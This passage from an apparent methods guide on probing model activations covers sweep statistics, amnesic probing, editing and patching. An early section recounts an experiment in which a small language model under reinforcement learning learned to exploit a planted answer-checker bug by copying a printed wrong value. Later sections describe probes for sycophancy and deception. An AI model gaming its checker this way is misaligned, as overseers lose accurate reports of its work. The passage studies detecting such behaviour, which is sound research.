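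The researchers acknowledge a flaw in their comparison with text: the text predictors saw only the task and the two latest interactions, while the probed model had read the whole history. In another experiment, they gave the model only the short text, about 26% of the full length, and probes on its activations reached 0.776 for compression and 0.761 for recall. The compression probe is then barely ahead of length and turn number, but the recall probe still leads word frequencies by about 0.15. A stronger text classifier might close some of that gap, particularly as the labels came from a language model's judgement. This matters less for the researchers' practical aim, because their finished system uses one model's activations to trigger compression and a separate model to act, so the first model only has to predict well.

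A small experiment in 2026 had the opposite outcome. The experimenter used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to solve sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and planted a bug in the answer checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus as a plus. The model never found this loophole by itself, so the experimenter printed the wrong value in the prompt as a "previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the printed number every time.

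A linear probe on activations averaged over the model's answer distinguished hacked answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998 on new prompts. It passed the shuffled-label control, scoring 0.54 with shuffled labels. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right 100% of the time, and the size of the answer alone scored 0.98. The probe scored 0.565 just before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

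The experimenter then tried to produce a less visible hack by rewarding only answers with at least four lines of working. Instead, the model stopped hacking and did the arithmetic, and its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This was one small model on one artificial task, with a single run of each kind, so it doesn't show that disguised hacks are rare elsewhere. The text check was also bound to beat the probe, because the label was defined by the answer. A probe is more useful when the label depends on something the output doesn't reveal, or when the probe can give the answer before the output exists.

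## Sweeps over layers, settings and checkpoints

Comparing an agent with a baseline takes one score for each, but researchers usually train dozens or thousands of probes to get those scores. In a sweep, they train probes over a range of choices that nobody can make confidently in advance.

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Layer | Linear probes may be able to decode a variable in some layers only |
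| Token or time step | The agent may not have computed the variable yet, or may no longer need it |
| Regularisation | With too little, the probe fits chance patterns, and with too much it misses real ones |
| Learning rate and training length | A probe that stops too early misses information in the activations |
| Probe size | A larger probe can compute more by itself |
| Random seed | Depending on the study, it changes the probe's starting weights, the data split or the agent |
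| Checkpoint | The agent's activations and its behaviour both change during training |
| Decision threshold | The cut-off between "yes" and "no" affects accuracy and F1, but not AUROC |

A sweep can reveal a variable that a single badly chosen probe would miss. But the highest score is misleading when researchers report it on the same data they used to select the probe.

### How picking the best score inflates it

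Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" half the time, and an agent's activations contain no information about it. Every probe then has an expected accuracy of 50%. On 200 independent test moments, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. A researcher who tries six layers with six regularisation strengths trains 36 probes. If their scores vary independently, the highest will on average be 2.1 standard errors above the mean, at about 57.5%, and the probability that at least one probe passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. With 1,000 probes, the expected highest score rises only to about 61.5%, so most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen.

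Test moments from an agent are rarely independent. If each episode supplies *m* steps, and ρ is the correlation between the probe being right at one step and at another step of the same episode, then

effective sample = number of steps / (1 + (*m* − 1) ρ)

With ten episodes of 20 steps and ρ = 0.3, the 200 steps provide as much information as about 30 independent ones (200 / 6.7). The standard error grows to 9.1 points, and the best of 36 useless probes should reach about 69%.

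Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes, and this correlation reduces the expected inflation. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8 and 200 independent moments, it falls from 7.5 points to 3.3. But a lucky test set raises all the correlated scores together, so twelve neighbouring layers at 56% are much weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be.

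*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measured the effect in networks that analyse brain-wave recordings. The researchers probed each network at its internal stages and compared the highest test score from any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data. The highest test score was 0.034 higher on average over 36 combinations of network, dataset and trained or random weights, and 0.191 higher in one case. The effective samples were small, because the test recordings came from only four people in one dataset and two in another. Not all of the difference is inflation, because the stage that does best on validation data is sometimes really worse.

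Other studies found that picking the best layer made much less difference. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, it added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, so the choice among them mattered little.

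*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible inflation, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 for two models. This is weaker evidence because the paper compared a tuned number of dimensions with a fixed eight. Neither score was the highest from a sweep on the test data.

### Training length, probe size and weight decay

Zhu and Rudzicz ran their sweep of more than 10,000 probe settings on a multilingual version of BERT, training the probes to predict parts of speech. They tried six learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001 and seven limits on training length, from 1,500 steps to no limit. They also varied the number and size of hidden layers and set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They averaged the results for each setting over four random seeds, and judged the probes by selectivity and by how much information the probe gained over randomised activations.

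Probes trained for fewer than about 24,000 steps, or four passes through the data, could be clearly worse, while training for much longer helped little. A small weight decay helped. Smaller probes were usually better by both criteria, but the smallest was not always best. Without weight decay, a probe with one hidden layer of 40 units did better than a linear one.

The result on training length matters most for negative findings. If a researcher stops training a probe early and finds nothing, the probe may not have finished learning. Layers can also differ in the size of their activations, so a learning rate that suits one layer may be too low for another. Rescaling every activation to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data reduces this problem.

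Linear probes need regularisation too. When a layer has at least as many activations as there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, varied the weight decay of linear probes on BERT's activations for German words. The gap between training and test loss grew as they weakened the weight decay.

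They recommend choosing the probe by its evidence, a quantity from Bayesian statistics:

*p*(labels | activations, probe family) = ∫ *p*(labels | activations, weights) *p*(weights) d(weights)

The evidence for a family of probes is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over the prior distribution of the probe's weights. A family that is too simple gives the labels a low probability, and so does one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. Researchers can therefore use the evidence to set the probe's weight decay and number of layers without a validation set. When Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe its own penalty, the best probe for English parts of speech had a large group of weights close to zero.

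The best probe also differed between networks and tasks. For word-level tasks, a probe with a hidden layer was usually best for BERT activations and fastText word vectors, while a linear probe was best for pure noise. Using one fixed probe for every network can therefore favour some networks over others.

When random representations do as well as trained ones, Immer and colleagues take it as a sign of overfitting. Their random representations were either noise or one arbitrary vector per word. An untrained copy of an agent is different because it processes real observations. If a probe does as well on the untrained copy as on the trained agent, the probe may be overfitting, or training may have added nothing. Tuning the probe's weight decay separately for each network helps distinguish these two explanations.

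### Conclusions that depend on a setting

Researchers often report that a middle layer represents a variable better than the last one. In nine of the 36 combinations in the brain-wave study, that conclusion reversed depending on whether the researchers picked the best stage on test data or validation data. For one network and a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the stage picked on test data beat the last stage by 0.006, but the stage picked on validation data scored 0.139 below it. A stage picked for its test score can never score below the last stage on the test data, because the last stage is one of the candidates. With some noise in the scores, almost any network will appear to have a middle layer that is better than the last.

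The stage chosen using validation data can change between runs. For another network on the same dataset, several stages had nearly the same validation score, and a different one was chosen in each run. The gain over an untrained copy was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for several behaviours and tested the probes on a new kind of data each time. For high-stakes conversations, the best probe averaged its scores over all tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with at most 0.687 for probes on the last token. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, a probe on the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the averaging probes did worst.

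The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference. Signs of high stakes, by contrast, were spread over the whole conversation. As with the sycophantic replies, averaging over an episode could hide a signal in an agent's activations that is clear when it picks up a key but faint afterwards.

### Reading a curve over layers

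The gridworld study *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, from December 2025, swept both layers and checkpoints. Its network learned to continue recordings of an expert visiting coloured squares on a 7 × 7 grid in a set order. There are four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit one after the other. The researchers trained ten copies of the network from different seeds and examined each after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 training steps. They fitted linear probes for the current subgoal at the input and after each of the six layers, for a total of 350 probes.

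If the four subgoals are equally common, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a linear probe with about 30% accuracy in the early layers can read very little there. The rise to about 50% midway through the network is harder to judge, because the first moves towards one subgoal often look like moves towards another, and even an ideal observer would sometimes be wrong. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent moved and revealed more about where it was going. To know how good 50% is, one would need the accuracy of an ideal observer who saw the same moves.

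Close to the output, probe accuracy falls again in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. A likely reason is that the last layer mainly has to supply the next move, so two subgoals that require the same move can have similar activations there even if the network distinguished them in earlier layers. The fall doesn't mean that longer training removed the subgoals from the network, although someone who probed only the last layer of the final checkpoint might have concluded that it did. The researchers also trained small modules that change the activations to steer the network towards a chosen subgoal. These modules worked best in the middle layers and generally worked better on new tasks when the network had trained for longer.

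Probe accuracy can peak later than the layer that computes the variable. In many networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a variable computed early can stay readable until the end. Suppose layer 3 computes whether the agent has the key, and layers 4 and 5 cancel some unrelated activity. The probe will then score highest after layer 5. The point where accuracy starts to rise is more informative than the peak, but it only shows where the variable becomes linearly decodable. An earlier layer may already have held it in a nonlinear form.

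The peak can also come from the network's design. For one network in the brain-wave study, an early stage scored 0.202 higher than the last one, even when the stage was chosen on validation data. The curve for an untrained copy had the same shape, so training had not created the peak.

Often the data cannot identify a single best layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's program would be correct, using activations from before the model wrote it. The researchers repeated the choice of layer and regularisation on 50 random splits of 444 tasks. The most common choice, layer 30 with one particular regularisation strength, was selected in only 16 splits, and the neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable from it.

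Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layers for reading a behaviour can be far from the best layers for changing it. Their probes read high stakes best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but changing activations at layers 6 to 10 had the most effect on the model's own judgement of whether a text showed either behaviour. For deception, the probes at every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on the training data. The researchers chose layer 12 because their rule was to take the earliest of the best layers, so the choice gives little evidence of where the model represents deception.

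### Reading a curve over checkpoints

Probe scores from an agent's own play are hard to compare between checkpoints, because the agent's behaviour changes too. The gridworld study largely avoids this problem because every checkpoint processed recordings of the expert. Researchers probing a reinforcement learning agent can run every checkpoint on the same recorded observations, as well as on its own play.

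Researchers should also fit a new probe at every checkpoint. If a probe trained on an early checkpoint fails on a later one, the network may still encode the variable, but along a different direction. Reusing the old probe tests whether the encoding stays the same, which is a separate question.

The best checkpoint can differ between variables. As one brain-wave network was trained, its advantage over an untrained copy peaked at 25,000 steps for recognising Alzheimer's disease, and at 5,000 and 15,000 steps for two datasets of imagined movements. The developers kept the 25,000-step version. Its score on the Alzheimer's data is likely to be somewhat inflated because they chose the checkpoint where that advantage peaked, and its scores on the other two datasets are below their peaks.

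### Choosing a probe without using the test data

Nested cross-validation separates choosing a probe from scoring it. For a sweep of 36 combinations of layer and regularisation, it works as follows:

1. Divide the episodes into five groups.
2. Set one group aside as the test set.
3. Divide the other four groups' episodes into three parts. For each of the 36 combinations, train on two parts and score on the third, in all three ways.
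4. Take the combination with the highest average score and refit that probe on all four groups.
5. Score it once on the group set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other groups as the test set, and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (3 × 36 + 1) = 545 fits, which usually takes little compute for linear probes. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. It is not an estimate for any single layer, because the selected layer may differ across the five rounds. Researchers should report how often each layer was selected.

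With plenty of data, one can use a single held-out test set instead. The researcher makes every choice on the training and validation episodes and runs the chosen probe on the test episodes once. If the researcher changes the probe because of the result and tests it again, the test episodes have become validation data. Researchers who study agents in a simulator can then record new episodes, which is harder with brain scans or a fixed collection of texts. The baselines should go through the same sweep, or the comparison will favour the agent.

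Plotting the full curve, with the untrained copy beside it, lets readers see whether a peak stands out from its neighbours. Researchers who want to make claims about individual layers or variables need to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. For the 36 useless probes above, the level becomes 0.05 / 36 = 0.0014, and a probe needs about 60.6% accuracy to pass instead of 55.8%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × its rank / *m*, and accepts that result and all those before it. This aims to keep the expected share of false results among the accepted ones below 5%.

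The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the probes are highly correlated. An alternative is to swap the label sequences between episodes, rerun the entire sweep and record only its best score, then repeat this process many times. The best score with the real labels must exceed 95% of the recorded scores.

Fixing settings reduces the number of chances to find something by luck, but only if researchers do it before they see results. The brain-wave researchers introduced their validation rule after seeing their first results, so they describe their study as exploratory.

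### What a random seed repeats

Training a probe with several seeds shows how much its score depends on randomness in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each of its probe designs with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss reduced test loss by only 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. The gap between the best design (0.025) and a simple linear probe (0.064) was much larger. The seed that did best on the test set often looked far better than the one chosen on validation data, as one would expect from picking the best of 100 results.

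Splitting the same data differently with each seed does not provide new data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their probing procedure on pure noise with five such seeds. When they treated the five scores as independent, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 22% to 37% of the time. Five identical scores would give a false-alarm rate of 23%, because averaging them does not reduce the error, but the test still divides it by √5.

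For an AUROC on a single test set with *n*₁ positive and *n*₂ negative cases, the standard error of a useless probe is

σ = √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₂))

With 100 cases of each kind, σ is 0.041. Wrongly assuming independence makes an average AUROC as low as 0.53 look significant. Hai and Li found that cross-validation adds variation, so they multiplied σ by 1.4, which was enough to reduce false alarms to 5% or less. The AUROC must then exceed 0.594 to be significant. They also applied the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections to their main groups of tests, and drew conclusions only from results that remained significant after correction.

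### The Why2Speak controls

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) combined many of these precautions. They studied Qwen3-8B, a language model, as it read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The model can write out its reasoning first, and they wanted to know whether it had decided before it began to reason.

They fixed the regularisation in advance and probed every second layer, with 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing. They chose the layer by cross-validation using only the training examples, and repeated this over ten splits. They compared the probes with a shuffled-label baseline and with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. They also made comparisons within each type of conversation, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising where a conversation came from.

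Before the reasoning began, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the words alone. Its score was about the same three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to answer directly, a probe at the same early point scored 0.997.

The late rise is far too large to come from the choice of layer. The early result is less certain because the measurements along the reasoning used only 196 examples, with about 59 in each test set, so a weak early signal could go unnoticed. Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal before the reasoning began when they used complete conversations rather than shortened three-line ones.

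Their shuffled-label control was also useful for a second target, which of five kinds of help the conversation needed. Chance is 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. Picking the best of 18 layers may explain the gap, because with roughly 60 test examples, the best of 18 uninformative layers would score close to 0.29. The probe trained on real labels scored 0.506 before reasoning, well above the shuffled-label score, but 0.335 at the end of reasoning, only slightly above it.

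Mendi and Bent also repeated the training of the model itself. To test how far its decisions depended on its written reasoning, they either cut the reasoning to its first half or replaced it with neutral text. They then measured how much more often the model kept its original decision with the first half than with the neutral text. Three training runs with the same reward for correct decisions gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each difference was statistically significant across the test examples, even though the second had the opposite sign to the other two.

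The three runs average 0.029 with a standard error of 0.053, so they do not establish an effect of this kind of training in either direction. Similarly, ten thousand test moments from one agent can give a precise probe score for that agent, but a claim about what a training method produces needs several separately trained agents, such as the ten in the gridworld study.

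## Whether the agent uses what the probe reads

A probe can have clean data, strong baselines and an honest sweep behind it and still read something the agent ignores. A made-up agent with two activations shows how. Activation *a* is high when the agent is near a locked door, and *b* is high when it holds the key. In the recordings, the agent usually has the key by the time it reaches the door, so the two are correlated. Let *k* be +1 with the key and −1 without it, each half of the time, and let

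*a* = *k* + noise with standard deviation 1

*b* = *k* + noise with standard deviation 0.5

The agent tries the door handle whenever *a* is above zero, whether or not it has the key.

To detect the key, the best linear probe weights each activation by one over its noise variance, which is 1 for *a* and 4 for *b*. The probe is right 98.7% of the time, and whether it reports "key held" matches whether the agent tries the handle at 84% of moments. Yet setting *b* to any value leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The probe relies mostly on *b* because *b* records the key with less noise, and the probe's training doesn't favour the activations that drive the agent's actions.

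### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that cannot help with its task. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. In similar versions, every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the unfiltered data. They then probed all the networks on separate sentences in which the property varied, and no word carrying the property appeared in both the training and test sentences.

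The table shows probe accuracy, in percent, for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors: property varied | Property constant | Random word vectors: property varied | Property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

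The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied in training. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which were taken from an earlier language task. Accuracy fell sharply when training started from random vectors instead, but it stayed above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less well, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information that training doesn't push it to discard.

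These experiments show that a property can be decodable without having been useful in training, but not that the trained networks make no use of it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still give different answers when the tense changes, and testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the tense and comparing the outputs.

### Removing what the probe reads

If an agent uses a variable, erasing the variable from its activations should impair its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

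1. Train a linear probe with weights *w* on the activations of one layer.
2. Multiply every list of activations by *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ / |*w*|², where *I* is the identity matrix. This sets the component along *w* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *w* unchanged.
3. Train a new probe on the result and project out its direction as well. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
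4. Run the rest of the network on the cleaned activations and measure its behaviour.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

With several classes, every pass removes one direction for each.

In the key example, *w* = (1, 4) and |*w*|² = 17, so the first pass replaces *a* with (16*a* − 4*b*) / 17 and *b* with (*b* − 4*a*) / 17. A new probe still detects the key with 77% accuracy, because *a* and *b* both carry information about the key and the first probe used only one combination of them. A second pass would remove the rest, but it would also set both activations to zero, leaving the agent unable to act sensibly.

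Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of the language model BERT, which has 768 activations per word. They measured how often BERT predicted the right word. Before they removed any directions, it did so about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
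|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but removing this information did not hurt performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The comparison with random removal can show little in the first row, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are.

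A further control tests whether the removal also took out other information. The researchers gave BERT the true label of the removed property as an extra input and retrained only its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

An average score can hide where a property matters. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words from their context, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An agent might likewise depend on a variable only at junctions or only when an opponent is near, so it helps to score those moments separately.

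The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where the information matters. For hidden words, probes read the part of speech accurately only in the last layers, but removing that information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, probes were more than 80% accurate at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11.

### When removal damages something else

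Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe rarely finds the direction of the concept alone. They prove that a probe can use correlated features even when the concept's own features allow 100% accuracy, not only when those features are too noisy, as in the key example. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the examples closest to it. If another feature also separates those closest examples correctly, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the margin-maximising probe uses it too. Projecting out the resulting direction then mixes the two features.

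In the key example, the first pass replaces *a* with 0.94*a* − 0.24*b*. Suppose the agent is just close enough to the door to try the handle, with *a* = 0.2, and holds the key, with *b* = 1. The new value is −0.05, and the agent no longer tries the handle. Such reversals happen at about 7% of moments. A researcher who saw the change might conclude that the agent uses information about the key, although its actions did not depend on *b* before the removal.

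Kumar and colleagues describe amnesic probing as inferring use from any drop in performance, but Elazar and colleagues require a larger drop than removing random directions causes. This control works with two activations. Removing a random direction would change about a quarter of the agent's choices, so the 7% that go wrong when the probe's direction is removed would not count as evidence of use. With 768 activations the control would fail, because removing a random direction would barely change *a*, while removing the probe's direction still would. The other control, in which the researcher supplies the true key status and retrains the output, would fail too. Wrong choices would drop from 7% to about 2%, because the damage came mainly from subtracting a copy of the key signal, and the true status cancels it. This improvement would seem to confirm that the agent had needed the key signal.

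Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers not to use an unwanted concept by keeping its value constant in the training data, then removed the concept by repeated projection. In a task that involved detecting contradictions between sentences, the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every correlation between concept and task that they tried, except zero. Stopping early did not help in an artificial task. By the time accuracy first dropped, changing the concept in the text altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, so the procedure had increased the classifier's dependence on the concept.

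For agents in a simulator, the earlier remedy for correlated variables works here too. If the researcher fits the probe on episodes in which the agent is often near the door without the key and often far away with it, putting weight on *a* does not help the probe predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues also recommend trying the removal on a network known not to use the concept, because if that network's behaviour changes, the removal method is at fault.

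### Editing towards a predicted change

A removal test predicts only that the agent will get worse, and many kinds of damage do that. An editing test predicts a particular change. The researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations,

*h*′ = *h* + α *w* / |*w*|

where α sets the length of the edit, and checks whether the agent acts as if the variable had changed. An agent without the key should walk to the door after an edit towards "key held", and return to looking for the key after the opposite edit. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were of this kind, as are edits to the plans of a Sokoban-playing agent, which a later section examines.

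Belinkov describes an early success by Giulianelli and colleagues, who trained a probe to read from a language model's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then used the probe's gradient to adjust the activations. The model did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, while its general word prediction hardly changed. The researchers concluded that probes can find features a model uses. This is compatible with the findings on phrase boundaries in BERT, since a network may use one decodable property and not another.

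Any large enough edit will change what a network does, so the edit along the probe's direction needs to be compared with random edits of the same length. In the key example, an edit of length 2 along the probe's direction raises *a* by 0.49, which is less than the average shift of 1.27 from a random edit of that length. In a network with 768 activations, the average random shift would be only 0.06, and the probe's direction would look effective because of the small weight it gives to *a*. Comparison with random edits is therefore a minimum requirement. A harder test is to compare the edit with edits along other probes' directions, such as one for distance to the door, and to check that it changes the predicted behaviour without changing other behaviour.

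Researchers also have to choose which direction to add, and many use the difference between the average activations with and without the variable instead of the probe's weights. In the key example, that difference is 2 for both *a* and *b*, so adding it would make the agent try the handle much more often. The edit would have changed the correlated variable as well as the intended one.

### The world models IRIS and DIAMOND

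In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used edits of this kind on a world model, a network that predicts what an environment will do next. Some agents learn mostly from such predictions instead of the real game. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced one such agent, IRIS, which outperformed humans on 10 of 26 Atari games after two hours of real experience. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND, the other model in Zhang's study, produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

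Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, then fitted linear probes and probes with hidden layers to predict the positions of the ball and paddles and, in Breakout, the score. The table gives the best *R*² over all layers for Breakout. A negative *R*² means the probe's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
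|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, hidden layers | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, hidden layers | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score are as easy to read from the pixels as from either model, so only the ball shows what the models add. Even there the baselines look too weak. A linear probe that found nothing would score about 0, and scores near −1 mean it fitted chance patterns. Zhang used the same light regularisation for every linear probe instead of tuning it for each input, and a 64 × 64 frame has thousands of input values, which a linear probe can use to overfit 8,000 training frames. In IRIS, a probe of the part that turns frames into tokens already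 reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so the transformer added only 0.02.

For the editing test, Zhang shifted the activations of IRIS's fifth layer along the probe directions while the model predicted Breakout, and measured the KL divergence between its next-token predictions before and after the edit. The size of the edit correlated with the divergence at 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

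That conclusion goes further than the evidence. For small edits,

KL ≈ ½ *c* α²

where *c* depends on the direction and is above zero for any direction that affects the output at all. If one tries evenly spaced values of α from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is itself 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same figure, and Zhang reports no random directions. The effects were also small. At the largest edit, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.002 means that the edit moved on average at most about 3% of the probability from some tokens to others. The divergence also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved in the intended direction, which was the interesting question. A stronger version would decode the predicted frames, measure where the ball is, and compare the shift with what random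 edits produce.

Even a clear success would show only that the world model uses the ball's position to make predictions. To show that the agent uses it, one would have to measure the agent's actions.

### Unnatural states and backup pathways

An edit can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the network's response to them is weak evidence of how it usually works. An agent that stops moving after a large edit may have stopped because its activations no longer make sense. Researchers can guard against this by keeping edits within the range that the activations cover in real episodes. They can also use patching, which copies activations from one real run into another. The copied values are then natural, but their combination with the rest of the network's activations may not be. For example, the patched layer may indicate that the agent has the key while its memory of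 the last ten steps indicates that it never found one.

Making the change in more than one way also helps. Zhang disabled the tokens of IRIS one by one, replacing each with zero, an average token or a random one. The 16 tokens ranked in nearly the same order of importance with all three methods, with rank correlations of 0.93 and above, so the ranking does not depend on one odd choice of replacement. The most important token covered the area of the score and the bricks.

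Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making a variable that the agent uses look unused. As with the two duplicate units described earlier, removing one record of the key may change nothing if the agent has another. Some language models have components that are almost inactive until a researcher disables another component, and then take over its function. Later layers can also recompute what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The projection had removed only what a linear probe could read, and other traces remained. If removing a variable has no effect, this is therefore only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use it, unless the researcher also checks that the variable stays unreadable in all later layers.

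### An edit that works by another route

Even an edit with exactly the predicted effect can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

The first unit stores *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Patching along a direction *v* of length 1 changes the activations of run B to

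*h*_B + (*v*·*h*_A − *v*·*h*_B) *v*

so that their component along *v* matches run A. The table patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 3.

| Direction | Activations after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Unit 3 | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 equally | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. It takes the difference between the runs from unit 1 and adds half of it to unit 2, which normally does nothing. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network stores *x* in the combination of units 1 and 2.

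Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown the model relies on the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers looked for the single direction that, when patched between sentences with different name orders, did most to make the model prefer "John". They searched both the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in this task, and the running total to which all layers up to the eighth add their output. The figures show how much of the correct name's lead the patch removed. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

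| Patched | Feed-forward block | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| Best single direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 14% | 128% |

The unread part of the direction is the part that later computation does not use. This definition is exact for the feed-forward block, where 3,072 activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect. For the running total, the researchers defined the unread part as what the three components that copy the name do not read. In the feed-forward block, removing the unread part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly helped the right name. Both results suggest that the direction worked through a dormant route. In the running total, patching the direction, the direction without its unread part, and the whole running total all had similar effects,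 as expected if the model really uses the representation. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward block's weights with random ones.

They report the same pattern for facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing a layer that did not seem to store it. Being able to change an output is weak evidence of where the information is normally stored.

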